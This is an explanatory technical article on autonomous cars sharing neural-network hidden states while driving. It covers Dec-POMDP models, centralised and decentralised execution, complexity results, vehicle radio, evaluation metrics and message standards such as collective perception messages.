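# Sharing hidden states between driving policies at execution time

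## Driving policies, partial views and vehicle radio

A car waits at an intersection to turn left across oncoming traffic. A truck opposite, also waiting to turn left, blocks the car's view of the lanes it has to cross. A third car, on the side street, can see those lanes and a vehicle approaching in them. Using only its own sensors, the first car has to either turn without knowing whether the lanes are clear or creep forward until it can see them. The third car could warn it about the approaching vehicle by radio before it starts to turn.

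Cars can send each other camera images, lists of detected objects or sentences. Cars that run on neural networks can also send hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a network computes between receiving sensor data and producing a driving command. These numbers encode whatever features of the scene training has made useful for driving. Sharing hidden states at execution time means that cars send each other these numbers, or numbers computed from them, while they drive, and that each receiving network uses them to choose its own car's next action.

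The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ranks the left turn across an oncoming vehicle's path among its top-priority pre-crash scenarios. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Unprotected Intersection Left-Turn Conflicts based on Naturalistic Driving Data*, extracted nearly 7,000 such encounters from recordings of ordinary driving. Cui, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *COOPERNAUT*, simulated the scene, including a truck. The approaching vehicle has no radio, so any warning has to come from another vehicle nearby. *Selective Communication for Cooperative Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2023) adds 30 background vehicles to this scene and lets the truck also report what its sensors detect. Researchers call the car whose decision is under study, here the one turning left, the ego car.

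### Policies, hidden states and execution

A policy is the learned function that turns the information a car has into a driving action. Its input is an observation, which is what the sensors deliver at one moment, such as a lidar (laser ranging) sweep that shows the truck but not the lane behind it. The action may be a setting of throttle, brake and steering, or a coarser choice such as "slow down" or "change to the left lane". A reward is a number that scores what happened, such as a large penalty for a collision or a small bonus for keeping up speed. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's internal weights so that actions leading to a higher total reward become more likely. Some driving policies learn without a reward. Cui and colleagues, for example, train theirs to imitate an expert program that has access to the positions and speeds of all surrounding traffic.

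One observation is often too little to act on. Suppose a motorcycle was in plain view a second ago and has now passed behind the truck. A policy that reads only the current observation has lost it. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls such policies reactive and warns that they can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history of observations. A recurrent network keeps that history in compressed form. At each time step t it combines its previous hidden state with the new observation,

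hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

and chooses the action from hₜ. The hidden state is a vector of fixed length, and after training it may still carry a trace of the motorcycle several steps after the last sighting.

A transformer, the type of network behind large language models and many recent driving models, instead splits its input into tokens, which for a camera image are small patches, and passes one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector with a weighted mix of information from other tokens, so the patch showing the edge of the truck can draw on the patch showing the signal. To do this, the layer computes two more vectors from each token: a key, which governs how strongly other tokens draw on it, and a value, which is the information they draw. The network stores the keys and values in a KV cache to avoid computing them again. A transformer's hidden state is therefore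 a large set of vectors, spread over tokens and layers. In *LACO* (Chen, Wu and Lee, 2026), cars transmit selected parts of the KV cache.

The weights change during training, which usually takes place in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. During execution, the finished policies drive with fixed weights, while their hidden states keep changing with every new observation. A training algorithm can use information that no car will have on the road, such as the true position of the vehicle behind the truck. The reward is also used only in training. As Amato points out, agents do not base their actions on rewards and can operate where none exist. At the real intersection, the ego car has only its observations, its memory and any messages that arrive. The most common methods rule out messages and assume decentralised execution, in which each car chooses its action from its own observations alone.

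### The Dec-POMDP, item by item

The standard mathematical model for a team with partial views is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), first presented in 2000, defined it for agents of any kind. In notation close to Amato's, the model is ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, and its nine items have the following meanings on a road.

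- I is the set of agents: the cars whose policies the designers train. Human drivers and cyclists belong to the environment.
- S is the set of states. A state describes the whole road at one instant, with the position and speed of every vehicle, including the one behind the truck. A starting distribution gives the probability of each opening situation.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to car i. In the simulator of Parada, Yu and Angeloudis (2026), in *IntNet*, a car can accelerate, decelerate, hold its speed or change lane to the left or right. A joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ) contains one choice for each car.
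- T is the transition function. T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that the road passes from state s to state s′ when the cars take joint action **a**. Whether two cars meet in the intersection depends on what both of them do, and the unpredictability of human drivers enters here as chance.
- R is the reward function. R(s, **a**) is a single number that all the cars share. Parada and colleagues build it from terms for speed, collisions and arrival, with a bonus for cooperative merging.
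- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that car i can receive. In *IntNet* an observation consists of 64 rays cast in a circle around the car, which detect other vehicles up to 80 metres away.
- O is the observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations once the cars have acted and the road has reached its new state. It captures sensor noise and blocked views. With the truck in place, the ego car's observation is the same whether or not a vehicle is coming.
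- H is the horizon, the number of time steps before an episode ends.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Most studies need only one of H and γ.

A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy for each car. If hᵢ now stands for car i's own history of actions and observations, the probability of a joint action is a product:

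π(**a** | **h**) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ).

The goal is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. The joint policy is a product with one factor per car, and decentralised execution formally means that each factor depends only on that car's own history. Parada and colleagues add a set of messages and a rule for combining them, so that each policy takes in messages as well as observations. Shared hidden states enter the model as these messages.

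Even small versions of the problem have a very large number of possible policies. If two cars each have five actions and a sensor that reports only "clear" or "occupied", then over three time steps each car can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different observation histories. This allows 5⁷ = 78,125 policies per car and about 6.1 billion pairs. A fourth step raises the number of pairs to roughly 9 × 10²⁰. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the finite-horizon problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time with as few as two agents, so no general algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. Their proof concerns finding the best possible policy in the worst case, whereas training is used to find a policy that is good but not necessarily the best.

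Traffic also fits the model imperfectly. A standard Dec-POMDP has a fixed team, whereas cars constantly enter and leave an intersection. *Topology Enhanced MARL for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making of CAVs* (2025) therefore lets the set of agents vary over time, and obtains the transition probabilities by averaging over what the human drivers might do. The shared reward is also an idealisation, because the owners of different cars all want to avoid a collision but would each like to go first.

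### What a car cannot know

Partial observability means that a car's observation does not determine the state of the road. Bernstein and colleagues describe a special case, the Dec-MDP, in which the agents' combined observations determine the state, though no single agent's observation need do so. The left turn comes close to this case because the ego car and the third car can together see the whole intersection. Communication can help most in such situations. It cannot reveal a vehicle that no connected car can see, and no sensor directly measures a human driver's plans.

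Training is also difficult because each car's expected reward depends on the other cars' policies as well as its own, so it shifts whenever they learn. This is called non-stationarity. Suppose cars A and B learn to merge at the same ramp. Early on, B brakes whenever A moves in, and A's policy adapts to that. After further training, B holds its speed instead, and A crashes more often even though A's policy and the road haven't changed. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), this instability invalidates the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent reinforcement learning, which assume an environment with fixed rules.

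Once training ends, the policies stop changing, but A is still uncertain about B. Amato notes that an agent whose teammates follow fixed policies faces a single-agent problem in which the state includes the teammates' histories. B's next action depends on what its sensors have registered so far, which A cannot access. A recurrent hidden state summarizes this history, which gives a theoretical reason to expect that sending it could help.

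### Vehicle radio

Vehicle-to-vehicle radio (V2V) carries messages directly between cars, without a cellular network or other base station. The radio in the car is called an on-board unit. A roadside unit is a fixed radio, on a signal mast for example, that exchanges messages with passing vehicles. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reserves the 30 megahertz from 5.895 to 5.925 gigahertz for these links. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) sets the technical rules for cellular vehicle-to-everything radio (C-V2X), which replaces the older dedicated short-range communications (DSRC). Under a later FCC notice, DSRC operations end on December 14, 2026. Studies of cooperative driving refer to both technologies.

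Many simulations model the radio with a simple distance rule. Parada and colleagues let cars communicate within 60 metres, a limit they chose to match DSRC, while Chen and colleagues assume 200 metres. Cui and colleagues instead mounted DSRC and C-V2X radios on moving vehicles, measured capacity and packet loss, and used the C-V2X results in their simulator.

### Test settings

The simplest setting is a grid world, where a car occupies one cell of a board and moves to a neighbouring cell at each step. Grid worlds run fast and suit early experiments on learning to communicate, but they leave out braking distances and realistic sensors. Parada and colleagues criticise earlier work on sharing intentions for these omissions.

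They use a modified version of Highway-env, a simple traffic simulator, with a highway, a four-way intersection and a lane merge. The simulated cars have speeds and move realistically. Human-driven cars follow fixed formulas that set their acceleration from the gap and speed difference to the car ahead and determine when they change lanes. SUMO and CityFlow are other widely used traffic simulators, as Donatus, Ter and Udekwe (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems*.

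CARLA is a three-dimensional simulator that produces camera images and lidar data, so a policy has to handle input similar to that from real sensors. Chen and colleagues place two connected cars, each with one front-facing camera, in the same CARLA neighbourhood among simulated vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

In all these simulators the policy's actions change what happens next, which makes the tests closed-loop. In tests on recorded data, the sensor readings come from real streets and researchers compare the policy's output with what the recorded driver did, but that output does not affect later readings. If the policy brakes late, the car in front is still where it was in the log, and small errors that would push a real car off course do not build up.

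Scale-model cars, which are small robots on an indoor track, use physical motors, clocks and radio links at speeds where a crash does little damage. Road tests with full-size vehicles are closest to actual use, but they are expensive, and it is hard to safely stage a hidden vehicle running a red light.

### Collision rate, success rate and driving score

Cui and colleagues define the collision rate as the percentage of test runs in which the ego car hits anything. Parada and colleagues use the percentage of episodes in which at least one connected car collides, so their rate tends to rise with the number of cars. If each of four cars had an independent 5 percent chance of crashing, 18.5 percent of episodes would count as collisions.

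A car can avoid crashing in a turn by never turning, so a collision rate needs to be paired with a measure of whether cars complete their trips. Cui and colleagues report a success rate, the percentage of runs in which the ego car reaches its target within the permitted time, without a collision or a prolonged standstill. Parada and colleagues report an arrival rate, the percentage of episodes in which all the connected cars reach their destinations.

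Many CARLA studies use a driving score, which combines progress and rule-keeping in one number. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define it for each route as R × P, where R is the percentage of the route completed and P is a multiplier that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction:

P = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ cⱼnⱼ).

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is the weight of each, which is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting another vehicle, and 0.4 for running a red light. A car that completes 80 percent of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light has P = 1/2.1, or about 0.48, and a driving score of about 38 out of 100.

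CARLA's maintainers replaced an earlier, exponential version of the driving score formula because a car could protect its score by stopping early, since driving on risked more than standing still. Chen and colleagues write the score as route completion × (1 − penalty), so a faultless drive has a penalty of 0 in their notation and a multiplier of 1 in CARLA's. Driving scores are comparable only when they use the same formula version and routes. On long routes, they vary enough from run to run that a small gap between two methods may be due to chance.

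## Decentralised control, central control and the cases between

A car that receives hidden states from other cars has more information than its own sensors supply, but it still chooses its own action. Execution-time sharing therefore differs from decentralised execution, where cars receive no messages, and from central control, where one controller chooses every car's action. The three are easiest to tell apart by what each action may depend on.

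### What each car's action may depend on

Let hᵢ again stand for car i's own history of actions and observations. Under decentralised execution, car i draws its action from a policy that has only this history as input:

aᵢ ~ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ).

In the left turn, the ego car's policy therefore has to act the same way whether or not the truck hides an approaching vehicle.

Under execution-time sharing, each car j computes a hidden state zⱼ from its history and from any messages it has received. It sends zⱼ, or a vector computed from it, to the cars in range. If Nᵢ is the set of cars whose vectors reach car i, then

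mᵢ = pool({zⱼ : j ∈ Nᵢ}) and aᵢ ~ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ, mᵢ).

The pooling rule combines any number of incoming vectors into one input, mᵢ. The ego car can now wait when a vehicle is coming and turn when the lanes are clear, provided that the third car's hidden state encodes the vehicle and the message arrives before the turn.

A central controller receives every car's history and chooses the joint action:

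(a₁, …, aₙ) ~ π(a₁, …, aₙ | h₁, …, hₙ).

This distribution doesn't have to be a product with one factor per car. Suppose two cars reach a crossing together and it doesn't matter which goes first. A central controller can flip one coin to decide which car goes. If each car flips its own coin, both go at the same time in a quarter of cases.

A central controller can carry out any decentralised policy by basing each agent's action only on that agent's own history, so the best central policy is never worse than the best decentralised one. There are also far more central policies. In Amato's example with four agents, four actions and five possible observations per agent, and histories of length ten, the number of decentralised joint policies has about 23.5 million digits, while the number of central policies has about 2.2 × 10²⁸ digits.

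### Centralised training leaves the driving decentralised

Most multi-agent methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) says that nobody seems to have defined the term formally. He applies it to any method whose training uses information or coordination that the agents will lack when they act.

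A common form of it trains a critic alongside the policies. The critic is a second network that estimates how much reward the team can still expect, and training shifts each policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. Because the critic works only in the simulator, designers can give it anything the simulator contains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the true state, all agents' actions and other agents' hidden states as possible inputs. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2019), in *TarMAC*, a system whose agents weight incoming messages by relevance, use a critic of the form

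Q(h₁, …, hₙ, a₁, …, aₙ),

where each h is now an agent's recurrent hidden state. They drop the critic once training ends.

Suppose cars A and B learn to merge in simulation, using a critic that receives B's hidden state. In one run, B's sensors have detected a cyclist, and B is about to brake. The critic can use B's hidden state to judge correctly whether A's move into the gap was a good one. That judgement changes the weights in A's policy, but the policy's input is still A's own history. On the road, A can predict what B will do only from that history and from how B usually behaved in training. This system's execution is therefore decentralised, however much information the critic used.

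Problems arise when the policy, and not only the critic, learns to rely on information from all agents. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) updates each agent's recurrent state during training from the fused observations of all agents. At execution without communication, an agent has only its own observations, so its recurrent state drifts away from the states the policy was trained on. The paper calls this "latent state drift", and one of its remedies is for each agent to update a local version of the state from its own observations.

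Published labels do not always match the formulas. The multi-agent transformer encodes all agents' observations together, then picks actions one agent at a time, each conditioned on the choices already made. Researchers often describe its execution as decentralised, but Amato points out that it needs centralised execution, and *ACPO* (2026) classifies it as centralised in both phases. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the heading "decentralized execution" for a stage in which agents exchange information over several rounds and update their hidden states before acting. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) distinguishes more clearly between methods with communication, in which agents broadcast information during execution as well as in training, and the plain method, in which they don't.

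### A crossing where one car must wait

A small example quantifies the difference. Cars A and B reach a narrow crossing at the same moment, and one of them has to wait. Each car's penalty for waiting is either 1 or 3, with equal chance and independently of the other car's, and each car knows only its own penalty. If both go, the team's penalty is 20. If both wait, it is the sum of their waiting penalties. The aim is to minimise the team's average penalty.

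With a fixed right of way, A always goes and B always waits. The average cost is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and the cars need no radio because both know the rule. The result is worse if each car goes only when waiting would cost it 3. When the costs differ, one car waits and the total cost is 1. But when both costs are 3, both cars go and the total is 20, and when both are 1, both wait and the total is 2. The average is (20 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 6. Each car has four possible rules: always go, always wait, go only at cost 3, or go only at cost 1. None of the 16 pairs of rules has an average cost below 2, so a fixed right of way is the best that decentralised cars can do here.

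If the cars pool what they know, the one with the lower cost waits. The team's cost is then 1 in three of the four equally likely combinations and 3 in the other, for an average of 1.5. The whole reduction comes from the case in which A's cost is 1 and B's is 3, where the fixed rule makes B wait instead of A.

The cars can do as well as a central controller with complete information if A sends B a single bit that indicates whether A's cost is 3. If it is, A goes and B waits, at an average cost of 2. Otherwise, A waits at a cost of 1 and B goes. The overall average is again 1.5.

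Traffic rules already coordinate cars that never communicate, and sharing improves on the rules by letting the outcome depend on something that only one car knows. How much it improves on them depends heavily on the cost of failing to coordinate. If the cost of both cars going were less than 4 instead of 20, the rule "go only at cost 3" would beat the fixed right of way without any messages.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) finds the same dependence in a problem with two rescuers. A victim is behind one of two doors, and each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80 percent of the time. The team scores 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. A planner with both signals averages 6 with either penalty considered here. If the penalty is 20, separate rescuers do best by ignoring their signals and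 always entering the same door, which averages 0. If it is 2, they do best by following their signals, which averages 5.36. Pooling the signals is therefore worth 6 points with the larger penalty and 0.64 with the smaller one, although the signals are equally accurate in both cases.

A theorem by Nayyar and colleagues, which Garrido-Merchán explains, applies to the cases between no sharing and full sharing. It uses an imaginary coordinator who knows only what all the agents know in common. Because the best action may depend on private information, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription, which is a function from that agent's private information to an action. At the crossing, the four rules open to each car are the four possible prescriptions. Without messages, the coordinator has to choose one pair of prescriptions for all occasions, and the best pair is the fixed right of way. Once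 A has sent its bit, A's cost is common knowledge, and the coordinator can choose a different pair for each value. The designers can work out the prescriptions beforehand and install them in the cars, so the crossing doesn't need a real coordinator.

Experiments with simulated traffic also suggest that decentralised cars can coordinate well. *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (Cui, Macke and colleagues, 2021) simulated a highway with an on-ramp, where 10 percent of the vehicles on the main road were autonomous and the rest followed a model of human driving. In one version, a single network received the speeds and gaps around up to five autonomous cars and set the acceleration of each. In the other, each autonomous car ran its own copy of the same policy and exchanged no messages. Outflow was 1,804 vehicles an hour with the central network and 1,797 with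 the separate copies, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only human-like drivers, it was 1,558.

However, the comparison was not quite even, because the separate policies also received the distance to the next junction, data on the next merging vehicle, and the average speed of traffic up to the junction. Without these extra inputs, they achieved only about 1,611 vehicles an hour. A real car might need messages to obtain the average speed, since its sensors can measure traffic only within their range. The experiment measured traffic flow, which a policy can maintain without being able to anticipate a hidden vehicle.

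### When sharing amounts to central control

At the crossing, one bit was enough to match a central controller. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, first published in 2002, prove a general result about when communication makes a team equivalent to a single agent. In each time step of their model, the agents observe, send messages, receive each other's messages and act, in that order. For cars, the premises of the result are as follows.

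1. All cars share one reward.
2. Messages are free, which means that sending them never lowers the reward.
3. Every message reaches every other car instantly and without error.
4. A message can contain the sender's complete observation.
5. Every car remembers all its observations and all the messages it has received.
6. Every car knows the model, knows that the others know it, and so on.

The proof first shows that no way of communicating beats sending the complete observation at every step. A car that receives everything can work out what the others would have sent under any other scheme, such as one where cars stay silent half the time, and can then act as it would have under that scheme. Full sharing can therefore match any other scheme, and may improve on it.

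If all cars send their complete observations and forget nothing, they all hold the same record of every car's observations up to the present. The team problem then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the single-agent counterpart of the Dec-POMDP. The states, transition probabilities and rewards stay the same, the single agent's observation is the list of all cars' observations, and its action is the joint action. A solution assigns a joint action to every possible shared record. Each car can store the whole solution, look up the joint action for the current record and carry out its own part. The cars therefore behave exactly as if a central computer controlled them, although they don't need one.

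The cars must all store the same solution. If both waiting costs at the crossing are 1, "A goes" and "B goes" are equally good, and two cars that break the tie differently may both go. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two agents score a point when they send the same symbol. One training run may settle on "always send 0" and another on "always send 1", and both score perfectly. But an agent from the first run paired with one from the second scores nothing. Cars from two manufacturers could have this problem even with a perfect radio link.

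### How hard the planning problem is

Full sharing also makes the best policy easier to compute. Pynadath and Tambe classify the problem of deciding whether a team can reach a given total reward within a fixed number of time steps. Their results for teams with partial views are:

| Communication | Combined observations determine the state | Combined observations leave the state uncertain |
|---|---|---|
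| None | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Possible, but may have a cost | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Free | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with memory that grows polynomially. NEXP is nondeterministic exponential time, the class in which Bernstein and colleagues placed the problem without sharing. Their proof assumes fewer time steps than states. According to them, exact methods in the worst case take exponential time for a single-agent POMDP and most likely doubly exponential time for the decentralised problem.

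The central problem is easier, even though it has many more policies, because a central controller can treat each shared record separately. It works out how probable each state of the road is, given the record, and looks for the best joint action from there. A car without messages cannot do this because, as Garrido-Merchán explains, it would need joint probabilities for the state and the other car's history. The other car has to estimate the first car's history in turn, and in general no finite summary captures all of these nested estimates. The two policies therefore have to be worked out together, across all the histories that either car might have.

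Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, report that adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity in any class of problem they considered. Their model attaches a penalty to messages, as Amato notes, so it corresponds to the middle row of the table and the result does not contradict the bottom row. When messages carry a penalty, the cars also have to decide when a message is worth sending, and that decision again depends on what the others know. Complexity drops only if sending everything is the best policy, which having a radio does not guarantee.

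Lower complexity does not in itself mean better driving. Pynadath and Tambe point out that removing all of a team's sensors also lowers the problem's complexity, from NEXP-complete to NP-complete, though the team would be expected to perform worse. The argument that sharing helps comes from their proof that full sharing is at least as good as any other scheme. The complexity results matter mainly for finding an exactly optimal policy, which designers of driving networks rarely attempt.

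### Which premises fail on a road

Pynadath and Tambe acknowledge that communication is rarely free in real settings, though it may come close in some. On a road, nearly every premise fails to some extent.

Cars in the same area share a limited radio channel, so one car's message uses airtime that another car may need. Messages also take time to arrive, so a car always acts on slightly old information about the others.

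Some messages never arrive, and the sender may not find out. Suppose A's one-bit message at the crossing gets lost with probability p, and B waits whenever it hears nothing. If A's cost is 3, the loss does no harm, because B would have waited anyway. If A's cost is 1, A waits for B to go, B waits too, and the team's average cost is 3 instead of 1. The average cost over all cases is 1.5 + p. If more than half the messages get lost, the cars would do better to follow the fixed right of way without communicating.

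The assumption of a shared reward is also doubtful when the cars have different owners. Suppose each car reports its penalty for waiting, the car with the higher report goes first, and a coin flip settles ties. If the other car is honest, a car whose penalty is 1 incurs an average penalty of 0.75 by reporting honestly and 0.25 by reporting 3. The proof that full and truthful sharing is best no longer applies when each car minimises its own penalty.

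For hidden states, the most important premise is that each message conveys the sender's complete observation, so that receivers can assemble the sender's full history. A recurrent hidden state is only what Amato calls "an abstraction of the history", and it keeps what was useful for the task the network was trained on. If the sender's network learned only to drive its own car, and that car is about to turn right, its hidden state may retain nothing about a motorcycle further down the road, even though the car's sensors detected the motorcycle and the ego car needs to know about it. Pooling can remove more information, since averaging 1 and 3 gives the same result as averaging 2 and 2.

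To be useful, a message needs to preserve only the parts of the history that would change the best joint action, as the single bit at the crossing shows. Training the sender and receiver together encourages this, but no theorem guarantees that the resulting hidden states will preserve that information. Matching a central controller is therefore the most that sharing hidden states can achieve.

### Three senses of "centralised"

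Much of the confusion over labels arises because "centralised" can refer to where information goes, where computation happens or who decides. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) makes part of this distinction by referring to the decentralisation of global information, joint actions or both. All three senses are needed to describe some borderline arrangements.

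| Arrangement | Where information goes | Where computation happens | Who decides | Kind of execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weights, no messages | Stays in each car | In each car | Each car | Decentralised |
| Every car receives all positions by radio | To every car | In each car | Each car | Sharing, but of positions |
| Roadside server averages hidden states | Through the server | Partly at the server | Each car | Execution-time sharing |
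| Cars exchange hidden states directly | From car to car | In each car | Each car | Execution-time sharing |
| Server returns an action to each car | To the server | Mostly at the server | The server | Central controller |

Cars can share a policy network's weights and still have decentralised execution, as long as each car runs the network on its own inputs. Kaushik, S and Krishna (2018), in *Parameter Sharing Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Multi Agent Driving Behaviors*, trained six simulated cars with one policy network and one pool of recorded experience, then ran the network on up to 20 cars. While driving, each car fed the network 65 numbers of its own, such as its speed and the distances to nearby cars, and had no access to another car's numbers. Identical weights can even make coordination harder, because two cars with the same deterministic policy will choose the same action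 if they meet in a perfectly symmetrical situation, so both go or both wait.

When every car knows all positions, each car still decides for itself, but it does so using global information. Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026), in *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, model a highway merge with nine vehicles, each of which picks its own action from the observed state of all nine. If each car could see everything relevant with its own sensors, this would be decentralised execution, and messages would add nothing. If the positions have to come by radio, the cars are sharing information while they drive, though not hidden states. Readers cannot tell from the notation which is the case. *ACPO*, for instance, writes its decentralised policies with the full state as their input. Positions also leave out relevant information, since two cars at a crossing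 can each know exactly where the other is without knowing how much the other would lose by waiting.

A roadside server that only averages the cars' vectors centralises communication but not control, because each car feeds the average into its own policy to choose an action. If the server breaks down, all the cars lose their messages at once. A small software change could turn it into a central controller. The cars would send the same vectors, but the server would run the final layers of the network and return a throttle and steering command to each car.

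Peer-to-peer exchange needs no server, and *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* describes it as more realistic than a shared oracle that sees everything. Removing the server does not limit how much the cars can know, because data relayed over several rounds can reach cars far outside the sender's radio range. Under Pynadath and Tambe's assumptions, cars that exchange messages directly behave exactly as a central controller would direct them.

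CommNet, an early system in which agents average one another's hidden states before they act, has been described as both centralised and decentralised. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016), which introduced the system, states that for agents with a common reward "there is no difference between each agent having its own controller" and treating all the agents as pieces of one larger model. It adopts the second view and describes a single network that maps all the agents' inputs to all their actions. Das and colleagues accordingly say in their text that CommNet uses a centralised framework in both training and testing, but their comparison table lists its execution as decentralised. They explain in the text that each agent needs only its own input and the average of the incoming messages, so the network could in principle run in separate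 pieces.

The two descriptions of CommNet are mathematically equivalent as long as every vector arrives. If the link fails on the road, a car that runs its own piece of the network can still compute an action from its own history, although that action may be poor unless training included missing messages. A car that depends on a server for its commands has no action until its fallback takes over.

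## What a hidden state carries, compared with other messages

The third car's lidar sweeps the street, its network turns the sweep into features, the features update a hidden state, and the hidden state leads to a driving action. The car could send the result of any of these steps. *You Share Beliefs, I Adapt* (2025) divides cooperative perception into three types by what the cars share: raw sensor data (early collaboration), features from inside the network (intermediate collaboration), or finished lists of objects (late collaboration). *INTACT* (2026) describes intermediate features as the dominant choice because they offer a good balance between rich information and the amount of data sent.

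This division covers only perception, but a driving policy may also have a memory and a plan. Some policies contain a world model, a network that learns to predict how the scene will develop, and a car could also send that network's internal state as a message. The table lists the options roughly in the order a car computes them.

| Message | What the receiver gains | What it leaves out | What both cars need in common |
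|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Everything the sensor registered, for the receiver's own network to interpret | Earlier moments | Data format |
| Intermediate features | Patterns that the sender's network has extracted from the scene | Details that were no use in training | Matching networks, or a translator between them |
| Recurrent hidden state | A summary of the sender's history, including objects now out of sight | Whatever the sender's task did not require | Policies trained together, or a translator |
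| World-model state | A basis for predicting what happens next | Whatever the predictions do not depend on | The same world model, or a translator |
| KV cache (as in LACO) | Details for each token and layer, from which the receiver can draw selectively | Tokens and layers that the sender drops to save space | Closely matching transformers, or a translator |
| Detected objects | Position, speed and type in known units | Objects the detector missed, and facts without a field in the format | A message standard |
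| Intention message | The sender's planned actions or path | The reasons for the plan | A format for plans |
| Natural language | Any fact, request or plan that words can express | Precision, and whatever the sender doesn't mention | A language, and conventions for using it |

Messages about the surroundings also need the sender's position and direction, because a vehicle to the sender's left may be straight ahead of the receiver. Feature maps usually represent the scene as a grid seen from above, so the receiver can shift and rotate them to match its own view. A recurrent hidden state is typically a single vector with no such grid, so the receiving network has to learn during training how positions relative to the sender relate to its own position.

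### Memory, uncertainty and a leaning towards an action

Unlike features computed from a single lidar sweep, the third car's recurrent hidden state can keep a trace of a motorcycle that has just passed behind a parked van. A conventional object tracker can also keep tracking the motorcycle for as long as its designers' rules allow.

A hidden state can also carry uncertain evidence. Suppose two cars each have a poor view of what may be a cyclist. The chance of a cyclist being there is 10 percent before any sensor data, and each car's own sensors raise it to 40 percent. If the cars report only objects that are more likely than not, neither reports the cyclist. But each view has multiplied the odds by six, from 1:9 to 6:9. If the two cars' errors are independent, the combined odds are 36:9, a probability of 80 percent. Hidden states can carry the weak evidence needed for this conclusion, but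 training does not guarantee that the receiver will combine it correctly.

Finally, a policy computes its action from its hidden state, so the third car's state may reveal, before the car's wheels turn, that it is about to pull out. An object list describes the car's surroundings but not what the car is about to do.

The same properties make hidden states risky to use. The motorcycle may since have parked behind the van, and the vector has no label showing how old that memory is. The third car's leaning towards "go" may reflect a clear path to the right, which is no reason for the ego car to turn left. Memory, doubt and leaning are mixed in the same numbers, so the receiver has no simple way to use one without the others.

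Experiments with language models give a rough measure of how much hidden states can add beyond text. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one model plans a household task in a simulated home and a second model carries it out. The second model receives the text of the plan, the hidden states the first model computed while writing it, or no message. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate on familiar tasks was 70.5 percent with hidden states, 64.3 percent with text and 62.1 percent with no message. On unfamiliar tasks, the rates were 65.4, 62.4 and 62.2 percent.

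Sharing hidden states did not always improve results. On a mathematics benchmark, a single model trained on written reasoning scored 38.4 percent overall, against 36.9 percent for the pair that shared hidden states. When the hidden states came from a different household task, success on familiar tasks fell to 61.4 percent, slightly below the result with no message. Du and colleagues also found signs that their compressed hidden states preserve several possible next steps where text specifies only one, but they infer this from how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words.

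### What standard vehicle messages contain

The basic safety message reports a car's own position, speed and heading, along with details such as its size and braking status. *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024), a standard from the American vehicle engineering society SAE, defines the message. Europe's counterpart is the cooperative awareness message. Neither would help directly in the left turn, because the approaching vehicle has no radio.

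The collective perception message fills this gap by listing objects the sender's sensors have detected. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023), from the European telecommunications standards body, requires an identifier, a measurement time and a position for each object. Speed, acceleration, orientation, size and type are optional. Each measure of position or motion comes with a margin of error at the 95 percent confidence level. A sender that is unsure of an object's type can list several types with a confidence level for each.

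The message can therefore express some doubt, within fixed fields. One optional field rates how well the sender perceives an object:

quality = ⌊(w₁a + w₂c + w₃d) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)⌋.

Here a is one point for every full 100 milliseconds since the first detection, up to 15. The rating c is 15 times the running average of the detector's confidence, and d is 15 times the running average of its success in detecting the object. Both are rounded down, and the brackets mean that the final result is too. Suppose a car first detected the doubtful cyclist 200 milliseconds ago, with an average confidence of 0.4 and an average success of 0.5. Then a = 2, c = 6 and d = 7, and with equal weights the quality is 5. A quality of 5 indicates a weak detection, but the receiver cannot recover the 40 percent probability from it. ETSI also leaves the confidence measure to each maker's system, so 0.4 in one car may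 mean something different in another.

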